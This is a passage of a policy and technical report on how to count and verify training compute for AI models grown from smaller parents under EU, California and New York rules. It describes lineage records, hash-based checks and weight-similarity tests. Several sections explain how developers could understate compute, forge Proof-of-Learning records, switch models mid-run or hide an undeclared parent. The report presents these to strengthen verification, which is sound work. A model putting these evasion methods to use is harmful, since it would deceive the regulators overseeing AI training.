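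*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a broader count. It includes all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, including discarded branches and the training of teachers for distillation, because developers can exploit a narrow definition to understate a model's compute. The total covers a whole project rather than the set of weights described by the family graph. This makes it harder to manipulate by relabelling activities, but someone must decide which research belongs to which model. Casper and colleagues accept that some of those decisions will be ambiguous.

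### Dropped layers, small contributions and missing figures

Depth up-scaling usually discards layers, but each of the 32 layers in SOLAR's parent survives in at least one of the two copies. The same is true of Granite 34B Code, so the discarded layers are not a reason to discount the parent's compute in either case.

When a developer prunes a model before enlarging it, the parent's full training compute still belongs in the sum, even though some trained layers are discarded. Suppose 24 of a parent's 32 layers survive. Those 24 were trained alongside the other eight, and their inputs or gradients passed through those eight at every step. A run with only 24 layers would have produced different weights, so counting three-quarters of the parent's compute would leave out some of the compute needed to produce the surviving layers.

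When a model has two parents, the total includes the compute used to train both, with any shared compute counted once. The result can be absurd when one parent contributes very little. For example, a developer might copy only the embedding matrix from a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then train all the other layers from random weights with 10²² FLOP. The full count would exceed the EU threshold, although the new model would probably be about as capable as any other small model with a good embedding matrix. The Commission's guidelines set no minimum share for inherited weights. A minimum would exclude such cases, but developers could then try to stay just below it.

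A more common problem is that the parent's compute is unpublished. A rough limit can sometimes still show that a model is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A model the size of SOLAR's parent, Mistral 7B, would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, and the largest training set among the examples in the Commission's annex has 36 trillion. SOLAR is therefore almost certainly far below it, even though its cumulative compute is unknown. A parent with 100 billion parameters would need only about 17 trillion tokens, a realistic amount, so a missing token count could make it unclear whether the model crosses the threshold.

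Casper and colleagues would allow reasonable estimates if developers document and justify them. They would leave out the parent model's compute if the parent is freely available and was made by someone else. They argue that records for open models are often inconsistent and that these models already give everyone a "zero-effort capability floor". A company that grows a downloaded model would then count only the compute it adds.

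This exemption would let a developer publish a half-finished model and then grow it without counting the compute already used to train it. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators may still want to count the compute used for a developer's own open releases from roughly the six months before the new model's development began. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. A developer could still avoid the count by waiting seven months, and two companies could avoid it by cooperating without a formal agreement.

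### Full, proportional and capability-based counts

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, point out that there is no standard way to measure training compute. They give several reasons for leaving out fine-tuning: it usually takes little compute compared with pre-training, downstream developers repeat it many times, and the evidence for scaling laws comes from pre-training. These reasons don't apply to the earlier runs that a grown model builds on. In FLM-101B, for example, those runs were pre-training, happened once and took 69% of the compute.

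A full count adds the compute of every ancestor without discount. A proportional count would discount an ancestor's compute according to how much of the ancestor survives. That could mean the share of the parent's weights that the child keeps, or the share of the child's weights that came from the parent.

The choice matters in the two-run example. Suppose the developer doubles the depth by copying every layer. All the parent's weights survive and all the child's weights are inherited, so both versions give 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the new layers start from random weights instead, all the parent's weights still survive, but only half of the child's are inherited. The second version would then count half of the first run, and the total would fall to 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. Under that version, a developer's choice of growth operator could decide whether the total crosses the threshold,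 even though the chips did the same amount of work in both cases.

A capability-based count assigns compute to the child model according to what it can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses the term "adjusted compute", taken from an Epoch AI article, for the compute that a model trained from scratch would have needed to match the performance of the model that reused earlier training. Calculating it requires knowing how much compute was saved by growing the model.

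The table applies these conventions to the two-run example. Du and colleagues found the 35% saving for a 7-billion-parameter model with a briefly trained parent. The 47% extra compute comes from the hypothetical case in the previous section, where the parent trained for much longer.

| Convention | Compute counted (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Last run only | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | no |
| Proportional, half of the child's weights inherited | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | no |
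| Full | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| Capability-based, if growth saved 35% | 1.66 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| Capability-based, if growth took 47% more compute | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | no |

Only the full count both accounts for the parent and can be calculated from the training records alone. A proportional count also needs a rule about whose weights to measure, while a capability-based count needs an estimate of a training run that never took place, and even the direction of that adjustment is uncertain. The parent in this example trained on 240 tokens per parameter, well beyond the range in which Du and colleagues would recommend growing a model, so a 35% saving would be optimistic.

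The full count includes all the compute used to produce a set of weights, even compute that may no longer contribute much to the model, as the embedding example shows. This is a fairly small problem for ordinary growth, where the child keeps most or all of its parent.

### Compute left out and compute never spent

A job-by-job count of the two-run example leaves out the 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the parent, which an accurate record of that training would restore to the total. If growth really saved 35%, training an equally good model from scratch would have taken 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP more than the full count. No record can recover this difference, because that computation was never performed.

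Pistillo and Villalobos treat these as two separate loopholes in what they call model expansion. In one, the parent's training and the training after growth are each below a threshold but exceed it together. In the other, the total is below the threshold, but the model is as capable as one whose training would have exceeded it. For example, two runs with a total of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a 35% saving would produce a model equivalent to one given 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training. The model would still be below the EU threshold even if all the compute from both runs were counted.

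To address the second loophole, they propose a lower threshold for grown models, so that equally capable models are treated alike whatever technique their developers used. From published experiments, they estimate the compute saving at between 20% and 76%. They suggest a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the EU, which corresponds to a saving of 50%, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP as a more cautious limit.

The published results are weak support for a fixed discount. The 76% comes from Mango's result on an image model with roughly 100 million parameters. Several of the other results come from LiGO, whose published savings leave out the compute used to train the parent. A regulator that counted the parent and also lowered the threshold by a saving of this kind would count the parent's contribution twice. A developer who saved no compute by growing a model would still face half the threshold applied to a competitor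 who trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves note that the experiments weren't designed to measure equivalent savings.

Better data and better optimizers also save compute, but these laws don't adjust their compute thresholds for those savings model by model. If a new optimizer and a growth operator each save a third of the compute, it is hard to see why only the growth operator should trigger a lower threshold. A regulator can account for all such improvements together by revising the threshold, which the AI Act empowers the Commission to do as algorithms and hardware improve.

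California's legislature considered a more direct approach in 2024. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, an early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This capability-based count would have covered a grown model with a low compute total. The legislature replaced it with fixed compute and cost thresholds before passing the bill, which the governor vetoed.

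### The European Union

The AI Act's presumption applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a general-purpose model. Before the Commission issued its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos thought "cumulative" probably covered the compute from both stages of training a grown model. Under the guidelines, when a developer builds a model from existing weights, "for example through weight initialisation", the compute that trained those weights counts. The guidelines don't mention growth, but a growth operator initialises a larger model from existing weights. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

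The two-run example would therefore count as 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold. The running total crosses it only after about 10.7 trillion tokens of the second run, but the developer can calculate the final total while planning that run, so the duty to notify begins before the second run starts.

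Estimates may be off by up to 30% of the reported figure. An honest estimate for this model could therefore be as low as 8.3 × 10²⁴, since adding 30% gives 1.08 × 10²⁵. Counting only the second run gives 7.2 × 10²⁴, which falls outside the margin because adding 30% brings it to only 9.4 × 10²⁴.

It is unclear whether a model and the larger model grown from it count as one model. The Commission regards everything a provider does after the "large pre-training run" as part of the same model's lifecycle. It mentions distillation, quantisation and the merging of weights as techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. On this approach, the 50-billion-parameter parent and its enlarged child are one model. But the second run uses twice as much compute as the first and could itself be the large pre-training run, which would make the child a new model. If the developer has already released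 the parent, treating the two as one model would seem to extend the child's classification to a parent trained with only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The guidelines also define training compute differently for smaller models. One sign that a model is general-purpose is that it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, images or video. For this threshold, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", and its paragraph on inherited weights refers only to the cumulative figure. The 14-billion-parameter model in the first section used 1.7 × 10²² FLOP after growth and about 1.01 × 10²³ FLOP including its parent's training. It exceeds the threshold only if the parent's updates count as updates "in the model". The lifecycle approach suggests that they do if the same company trained both models.

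Different rules apply to a company that modifies another company's model. The company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose another company had grown each of these parents:

- In the two-run example, the second run takes twice the parent's compute, so the company would become the provider.
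- Granite 34B Code also used about twice its parent's compute after growth, with the same result.
- Falcon3-10B used only about a fifth, so the company would normally not become the provider, even though the model gained new layers and trained on 2 trillion more tokens.

The Commission justifies a relative limit by noting that larger models need more compute to train on a given amount of data. Growth complicates this because the modified model is larger than the original. A third of the 50-billion-parameter model's compute is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training at the same size would reach that amount after 4 trillion tokens, but training the 100-billion-parameter child would reach it after 2 trillion.

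If the original model already has systemic risk and the company becomes the provider of the modified one, the Commission presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The guidelines are less direct about an original model below the threshold. Their paragraph on inherited weights makes no exception for weights from another company, so on a plain reading the compute from both companies' runs would be added together. The company in the two-run example would then have to report compute that it didn't use, and it may not know the amount.

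The guidelines only partly cover cases where the parent's compute is unknown. If a company doesn't know the parent's compute and can't estimate it, the company becomes the provider when its own training compute exceeds a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a parent with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other parent. Training a model of SOLAR's size would reach the lower limit, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, after roughly 520 billion tokens. These limits determine who is responsible for the model, but they don't give a figure for the parent's compute in the cumulative total.

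The Commission treats distillation more leniently than growth because it doesn't count the teacher's own training. It does count the compute a teacher uses to generate private training data, but this is much less. A 50-billion-parameter teacher would need about 10²³ FLOP to generate 1 trillion tokens, or 3% of its training compute in the example. A developer close to the threshold could therefore reduce the count by distilling the small model into the large one instead of copying its weights, although the large model would then have to start from random weights.

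### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (*California SB 53*, 2025, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

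The two-run example comes near this threshold if both models are ten times larger. The parent then has 500 billion parameters and takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the child has 1 trillion and takes 7.2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.08 × 10²⁶. If enlarging a model and training it further is a material modification, both runs count and the child is a frontier model. A developer might argue that the second run is the original training run of a new model, in which case neither run crosses the threshold. The first reading fits growth better, since the child's weights come from a preceding model. But the law lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which leave a model's shape unchanged, and doesn't mention a change of size.

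On the plain wording of SB 53, a model grown from another company's model could be a frontier model with no frontier developer. Most duties under the law fall on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained a frontier model and has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Suppose company A trains the 500-billion-parameter model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and releases it, and company B downloads and grows it. Company B's model may be above 10²⁶ when the parent's compute is included, but company B has used only 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations itself.

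The outcome is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend for open models, though they would make an exception for a developer's own recent releases. SB 53 needs no such exception because, if company A grew its own model, both runs would count as compute it had used, no matter how long it waited or whether it had published the parent.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same wording as California's definitions for frontier models, frontier developers and modifications to a preceding model. It is therefore equally unclear how the New York definitions apply to growth, and they have the same gap when the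 parent model comes from another company.

New York's text defines "person", a term missing from SB 53's own list of definitions, to include any "group of persons acting in concert". Two companies that agreed to split a training run, with one training the parent and the other growing it, could therefore count as a single developer. The definition could cover informal arrangements, which Casper and colleagues' category of formal partnerships would not. It wouldn't cover a company that only downloads a public model.

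The original RAISE Act also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amendment removed that provision. The provision probably would not have applied to grown models, since growth isn't distillation, but it did connect a model's legal status to the model it came from, regardless of how much compute the new model's own training used.

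AGORA's text of SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any necessary updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability-based count would do badly on all three. A full count does well on the first two when the developer trained every ancestor, but outsiders can verify it only if they have evidence about every training run.

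## A lineage record that can follow a change of shape

Counting all of a grown model's compute requires evidence of which training runs led to it. When one run simply continues from another, a file hash can provide that evidence. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, always the same one for the same file. Changing a single bit gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. If the checkpoint at the end of one run has the same hash as the checkpoint at the start of another, the later run continued from the earlier one.

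A growth operator breaks this link because the child's starting checkpoint is a different file from the parent's final one. Comparing the shapes of the weight matrices doesn't help, since a 32-layer parent and its 48-layer child don't match, while unrelated models often do because many developers use the same dimensions. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a paper on testing whether one language model descends from another, notes that a hash no longer matches after any change to the weights. It adds that model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, depend on the honesty of whoever distributes the model.

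A lineage record can restore the link between a parent checkpoint and its child by describing the calculation that turned one into the other. Anyone with the parent and the record can repeat the calculation and check whether it produces the child.

### What the record contains

Suppose a developer trains a 32-layer model with 7.2 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. The developer then uses SOLAR's layer arrangement to enlarge it to 48 layers and 10.7 billion parameters, and trains the child on another 500 billion tokens. The record has three entries, one per column. The hashes are invented and shortened.

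| Field | Parent's run | Growth step | Child's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | random, from the seed | 7c1e… | b92f… |
| Operation | training | copy layers 1–24, then layers 9–32; copy all other weights once | training |
| Code and settings | 51d0… | a38b… | 66f4… |
| Random seed | 48213 | none | 9077 |
| Number format of saved weights | bfloat16 | bfloat16 | bfloat16 |
| Optimizer state | saved, 03ad… | discarded; averages restart at zero | saved, d17c… |
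| Data | 2 trillion tokens, 2be9… | none | 500 billion tokens, f405… |
| Resulting weights | 7c1e… | b92f… | e650… |
| Compute | 8.6 × 10²² FLOP | practically none | 3.2 × 10²² FLOP |

The child's cumulative compute is about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. This exceeds the EU guidelines' threshold of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, though neither run reaches it alone.

The growth entry lists the copied layers because a name such as "depth up-scaling" doesn't specify which ones the developer copied. A hash also identifies the parent more precisely than a name does. For example, the parent of Granite 34B Code was an intermediate checkpoint of the 20-billion-parameter model, and its hash differs from that of the released version.

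The optimizer state needs its own field because nobody can repeat the child's first training steps correctly without that state. *OVIG* (2026) and *SciCheck* (2026), two schemes for verifying training, include it in the checkpoints that a developer commits to. In a growth entry, the field has to specify whether the developer discarded the parent's averages, copied them, or rescaled them as Shen and colleagues did.

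Each entry would also contain the hash of the entry before it and the developer's digital signature. Anyone who later changed the parent's compute figure would have to replace every entry after it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a general move from editable logs to records of this kind. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) requires a signed record for every transformation of a model, which would include growth, although both of its test cases were fine-tuning. Chips that hash checkpoints during training could make false entries harder to create.

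Hashing each weight matrix separately is better than hashing only the whole file, because saving the same weights in another file format changes the file's hash. A Merkle tree combines the separate hashes by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value called the root remains. The root identifies the whole checkpoint, and a developer can prove that a matrix is part of the checkpoint by supplying that matrix and a few intermediate hashes.

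### Reapplying the operator

To verify the growth step, a checker would:

1. load the parent and confirm that its hash is 7c1e…;
2. run the growth code with the recorded settings;
3. hash the result and compare it with b92f…;
4. confirm that the child's training run started from b92f….

Without the last step, the developer could have produced a correct child for the record and trained a different model.

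This takes very little time or compute. At two bytes per weight, the parent takes up 14 gigabytes and the child 21, so hashing both takes less than a minute at one gigabyte per second. Copying layers involves no arithmetic. An operator that rescaled every weight would need about 10.7 billion multiplications, roughly 3 × 10⁻¹³ of the compute in the child's own training run. If the files also included Adam's averages and stored every number in four bytes, they would total about 214 gigabytes and take under four minutes to hash.

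If the operator only copies layers, the checker can verify the whole step without the weights, by comparing the parent's list of 32 layer hashes with the child's list of 48. Layer 25 of the child is a copy of layer 9 of the parent, so the two layers have the same hash, provided that the hashes cover the values and not the layer numbers. This doesn't work for an operator that changes the values, because the hash of a weight matrix can't be used to work out the hash of the same matrix with every value halved.

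### Arithmetic that needs care

A hash comparison fails if even one weight differs in its last binary digit, so the checker has to reproduce the developer's arithmetic exactly.

HyperCloning's division by two is exact for nearly all weights, because computers store a weight as a fraction multiplied by a power of two, and halving lowers the exponent by one without changing the fraction. The exceptions are weights near the smallest magnitudes the format can store. In the 16-bit format float16, precision starts to fall below about 0.00006, and a model with billions of weights has many that small. Some software replaces such numbers with zero, while other software rounds them. The bfloat16 format has a much wider range, so the problem almost never occurs there.

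The record has to specify each arithmetic operation, its precision and the point at which the result is rounded, because these choices can change the resulting weights. Net2WiderNet divides by three whenever a neuron ends up with three copies, and *LEMON* uses a factor of √(2/3). Both calculations require rounding, and different ways of doing them can give different answers. With three significant digits, 3.00 ÷ 3 is 1.00, but multiplying 3.00 by one third, rounded to 0.333, gives 0.999. Binary arithmetic has the same problem in later digits. The record also has to identify the exact file that the operator read. Many developers keep 32-bit weights during training and publish 16-bit ones, and dividing before rounding to 16 bits can give a different last digit from rounding before dividing.

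Sums cause a similar problem. A computer rounds after each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the numbers. Drop-Upcycling draws new weights with the same mean and standard deviation as the ones they replace. If the checker's standard deviation differs in the last digit, many of the new weights may differ too. The developer can avoid this by recording the calculated mean and standard deviation.

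To reproduce random noise, the record needs the seed, the name and version of the random-number generator, and sometimes the type of chip, since the same seed can give different numbers on different hardware. Saving the noise itself would be simpler but would make the check meaningless, because any model can pass as the child of any other model of suitable size if the "noise" is the difference between them. A developer could then declare a parent trained with little compute in place of the real one. Generating the noise from a short seed prevents this because the seed is too short to encode that difference.

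Learned maps are even harder to check. Repeating the short training that produces a LiGO map takes little compute, but two runs on graphics processors rarely give identical results. The developer could store the map and specify the arithmetic for applying it. The checker would then apply the stored map and compare hashes, and separately repeat the training to see whether it produces roughly the same map. Repeating the training matters because a map with millions of free entries could also carry information from an undeclared model.

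### Checking the training runs

The training entries are much harder to verify, since repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed repeating only parts of the run. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the settings, a list of the data in each batch and hashes of that data. A checker loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next one and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. The paper suggests checking the intervals where the weights change most, because a false record is most likely to have a gap there.

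Repeated weights never match the originals exactly because chips and software differ, so the checker has to accept a small distance between them. This tolerance is one of the method's main weaknesses. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a dishonest developer could produce a false record that passes the check with much less compute than honest training takes. It also found that a predictable rule for selecting intervals lets the developer influence which ones the checker examines. The paper concludes that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without solving open problems in the theory of how neural networks learn. The growth step can be checked more reliably than the training runs before and after it, because an exact hash comparison needs no tolerance.

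Later schemes fix the selection problem. In *SciCheck*, the developer publishes a Merkle root of the checkpoints after each pass through the data. A random draw, made only after publication, determines which segments the checker will repeat. The developer can then delete the rest, which saves a lot of storage. In the sample record, a full save of the child with 32-bit numbers takes 128 gigabytes, so saving every thousandth step of a 125,000-step run would take about 16 terabytes.

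In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) log every update with a compact fingerprint of the weights and repeat about 1% of the updates during training. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two processors, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. If a run contains k false updates, the chance that the repeats include at least one is 1 − 0.99^k, or 63% for 100 false updates and 95% for 300. The fingerprints provide a further check.

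Their method assumes that the checker already has the starting weights and optimizer state. For a grown model, a verified growth step supplies both. But the fingerprints depend on the dimensions of each weight matrix, so a developer who widened the model would probably have to start a new log at that point.

Because many runs start from existing weights, Jia and colleagues require a proof for those weights too, and for any earlier weights they came from. They call this a chain of trust. The probabilities of acceptance multiply along the chain, so if the check accepts each honest run with 98% probability, it accepts an honest history of two runs with about 96%. They assume that each run starts with exactly the weights that the previous one produced, so a grown model needs the growth entry as an extra link. A checker who has already verified a parent can reuse the result, so a parent with many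 children needs checking only once.

For compute accounting, the most worrying false entry is one that leaves out part of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested this by adding undeclared data to one segment of a run. Repeating the segment revealed the addition, and so did an unusually large change in the weights. They warn that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape notice. That is serious if the hidden data is harmful, but it matters much less for a compute total, because hiding 5% of the training would lower the total by 5%, well within the 30% margin that the EU guidelines allow for estimates.

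### A parent that nobody declared

A checker can confirm only the links that a record contains. Suppose the developer deletes the first two columns of the sample record and claims that the child started from random weights. Every segment of the child's run would still pass the check, because that run happened, but the declared compute would fall from 1.2 × 10²³ to 3.2 × 10²² FLOP.

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, describes a similar trick, in which a developer could report one long run as several short ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended. The paper proposes requiring every run to generate its starting weights with a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that a checker can regenerate the weights and compare them with the first checkpoint. A rule for grown models would have to exempt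 runs that start from a declared and verified growth step, so that only the oldest ancestors need a seed.

The seed has to be short so that nobody can hide a trained model in it. The sample parent's 7.2 billion weights take up about 115 billion bits at 16 bits each. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and the chance that any of them produces something resembling a trained model is practically zero.

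Jia and colleagues had suggested a statistical test to see whether each layer's starting weights follow the claimed random distribution. Choi and colleagues consider such tests too loose, because a dishonest developer can still choose a convenient starting point that looks random. They calculate the seed from the training data instead:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), r)

where H is a hash function, d₁ to d_a are the pieces of training data, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data gives a different seed, so the developer can't decide on the weights first and then find data to justify them. A checker needs only the hashes of the data to recalculate the seed.

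When new data arrives in large batches, Choi and colleagues calculate a new seed for each batch and use it to set the order of the data. The same procedure could work for a grown model, with the child's seed setting the order of its data and any random choices in the growth operator. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data during training.

A correct seed doesn't prove that training started from the weights it produces. The developer could declare genuine random weights, record a few segments honestly and then switch to a model trained elsewhere. Choi and colleagues simulated this by joining two training runs of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between neighbouring checkpoints jumped at the join, which would lead a checker to rerun that segment.

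They also found a way to detect the switch without repeating any training. A model predicts recently seen text slightly better than comparable new text, and this advantage peaks at the first checkpoint after training on it, then gradually fades. After the switch, the model showed no trace of the earlier data. Testing 1% of the data in each segment this way and checking the seed takes about 1.3% of the original training compute. A growth step changes the weights just as abruptly, but a checker can reproduce it from the declared parent and operator.

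None of this reveals a parent's training run if the developer reports nothing. Shavit's wider proposal addresses that case with chips that occasionally log a hash of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to account for every logged hash with a training record. A hash logged during the parent's run would lead inspectors to the missing entries. This would only work for parents trained on monitored chips, not for older models or those trained in countries outside the system.

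### What existing formats can express

Developers already publish some lineage information, mostly in formats that they designed for other purposes.

On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a model card can name one or more base models. The *Hub documentation* lists four relationships to a base model that the site can infer or the developer can set: adapter, merge, quantized and finetune. None describes a change of size, so the developer of a grown model must choose the nearest one, probably finetune. The base-model field holds the name of a repository, whose contents can change, and has no place for a layer map or a compute figure.

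Model signing is more rigorous but covers less. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signed list of a model's files with a hash for each. It shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. NVIDIA uses the format, and IBM's *Signature verification* instructions explain how to check signatures on its Granite models. A signature on a grown model provides no information about the parent. The specification reserves space for custom fields, but Maruseac and colleagues say support for them is still to come. They also plan to add details such as training data sources and hardware.

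Bills of materials come closer to what a growth record needs. These are machine-readable lists of a product's components, originally for software, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models. SPDX's *RelationshipType* page defines relationships such as "ancestorOf", "descendantOf" and "trainedOn", but none for growth. A developer could describe the growth step as a build, the process that turns source files into finished software, with the parent as input and the child as output. SPDX also has fields for a build's parameters and the hash of its configuration, which could hold the layer map, the seed and the identity of the growth code.

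SPDX 3.1 became available as a release candidate in January 2026. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, reports that it increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76 and captures more information about provenance. Her presentation doesn't mention growth or inherited compute, and SPDX notes that features may change before the final release.

CycloneDX 1.7 became an international standard in December 2025 as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025). Its pedigree section lists a component's ancestors, descendants and variants, and is meant for components that someone has copied and modified. Its formulation section describes how something was made. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* gives training AI models as an example. Developers can also add properties under names they choose.

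| Format | Identifies the parent | Describes the growth operator | Gives inherited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face base-model field | by repository name | no | no |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | no | no | no |
| SPDX 3.0.1 | as an ancestor or build input | through general build fields | only as free text |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | as an ancestor | through a general description | only as a custom property |

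A developer could therefore fit the whole sample record into SPDX or CycloneDX today. But another developer might use a different name for the same operator, or put the compute figure in a different field, where software that adds up compute along the chain would miss it. A short shared vocabulary would solve most of this. It would list common operators and the settings each one requires, and define one field for a run's own compute and another for the cumulative total. The entries would still be only the developer's declarations until someone checked them.

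### Secret weights and other companies' parents

To reapply an operator, a checker usually needs two complete sets of weights, which a developer may want to keep secret. Choi and colleagues' method also requires the training data and code, and they leave confidentiality to future work.

For an operator that only copies layers, the lists of layer hashes avoid most of the problem. They reveal which layers the developer copied and, if the parent is public, which model it was, but not the weights. For other operators, Shavit's proposal is workable. The developer first gives the checker only hashes of the record. Later, the developer loads the real files onto an offline cluster that both sides trust, and the checker learns only whether the files match the hashes and pass the tests. Repeating training segments on such a cluster requires suitable AI chips, but a single ordinary server could reapply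 most growth operators.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for a shared machine by letting a developer convince a checker that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training update this way and combine the proofs into one certificate for the run. Liu and Sharma consider these methods too slow for practical use, citing one that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, the 10.7-billion-parameter child would need up to 18 minutes per update, or about four years for 125,000 updates. A slow proof might be acceptable for a growth step, which happens only once and is much simpler than a training update. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) already allows for statements that compare two states of a model, one of them a secret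 reference checkpoint. Its proofs concern how well a model scores on chosen text, so a growth operator would need a separate proof.

When another company trained the parent, the difficulty of completing the record depends on what that company has published. If SOLAR's developers supply the hash of its starting weights, anyone can download Mistral 7B and check whether those weights consist of the right 48 layers. Mistral 7B's training compute is unknown, so the record should list it as unknown, with an upper limit if possible. If the field is blank, software that adds up the entries may treat it as zero.

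If the parent checkpoint is secret, its owner could sign a statement giving its hash and cumulative compute. The child's developer would attach the statement to the growth entry without seeing the parent's training records, and a regulator could ask the owner directly for evidence. The owner has little reason to provide one unless a law or licence requires it.

Some parent models will have no usable record. Their developers may have deleted the checkpoint, never saved the seed or gone out of business. *Training Leaves Traces* notes that Proof-of-Learning can't help with released models whose developers kept no training logs. For those models, investigators have to look for evidence of ancestry in the weights.

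## Finding a parent model from the weights alone

An inspector who has a model's weights but no reliable record can still look for evidence that it was grown from a smaller one. Layers or neurons that resemble each other unusually closely can be such evidence, and the inspector can find them without knowing which model was the parent. If the inspector also has the weights of a suspected parent, a statistical test can show whether the two models are related. The best of these tests recognize fine-tuned models almost without error, but researchers have tried them on very few grown models.

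### Traces inside the child

Immediately after growth, the traces are exact. In a model with SOLAR's layer arrangement, layers 25 to 40 are copies of layers 9 to 24. An inspector who compared every layer with every other would find 16 identical pairs, each 16 places apart. That is enough to work out the parent's depth. If the parent had L layers and the developer dropped m of them from each copy, then

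layers in the child: 2 × (L − m) = 48

distance between copies: L − 2m = 16

which gives m = 8 and L = 32.

Widening a model leaves repeated coordinates in its weights. After HyperCloning, one half of the embedding matrix repeats the other, and every matrix inside the layers consists of four identical blocks. Net2WiderNet copies neurons picked at random, so finding the copies requires comparing each neuron with all the others in its layer. Padding with zeros creates no duplicates but leaves blocks of zeros. In a mixture of experts made by plain upcycling, the experts in each layer are copies of one another.

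A learned map such as LiGO's leaves a subtler pattern. If it blends 6 layers into 12, each of the 12 new query matrices is a combination of the same 6 widened matrices.

Further training weakens these patterns at different rates. Blocks copied with MIDAS stayed similar until the end of training, whereas HyperCloning's duplicates diverged in most layers. Experts created with Drop-Upcycling resemble each other only weakly from the start.

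Similarity between a model's layers can also mislead. Neighbouring layers in ordinary models are partly interchangeable, so the inspector needs to know how alike layers usually are in models that never grew. A model that grew in stages within a single declared run, as with MIDAS, would also contain the same sort of repeats as one that grew from an undeclared parent. The repeats are a reason to ask for the earlier checkpoint, but they don't show whether the developer left anything out.

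### What counts as related

To go further, the inspector needs a candidate parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their training started from separate random weights. Two models can therefore be independent even if they trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other. This definition suits compute accounting fairly well, since the European Commission's guidelines also leave out the teacher's own training when counting the student's compute.

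Two models that started from the same random seed count as related in a weight comparison, even if neither inherited any training from the other. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, showed this with four small models, combining two seeds with two datasets. Their test linked models that shared a seed but not models that shared only data. Tong and colleagues, in *SeedPrints*, likewise report that the random starting weights leave a trace that lasts through large-scale training. A positive result is therefore evidence of a common origin, which usually but not always means shared training.

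All the tests below require access to the models themselves. Tests that use only a model's answers, such as those in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), provide a different kind of evidence.

### Comparing a pair of models with shuffled copies

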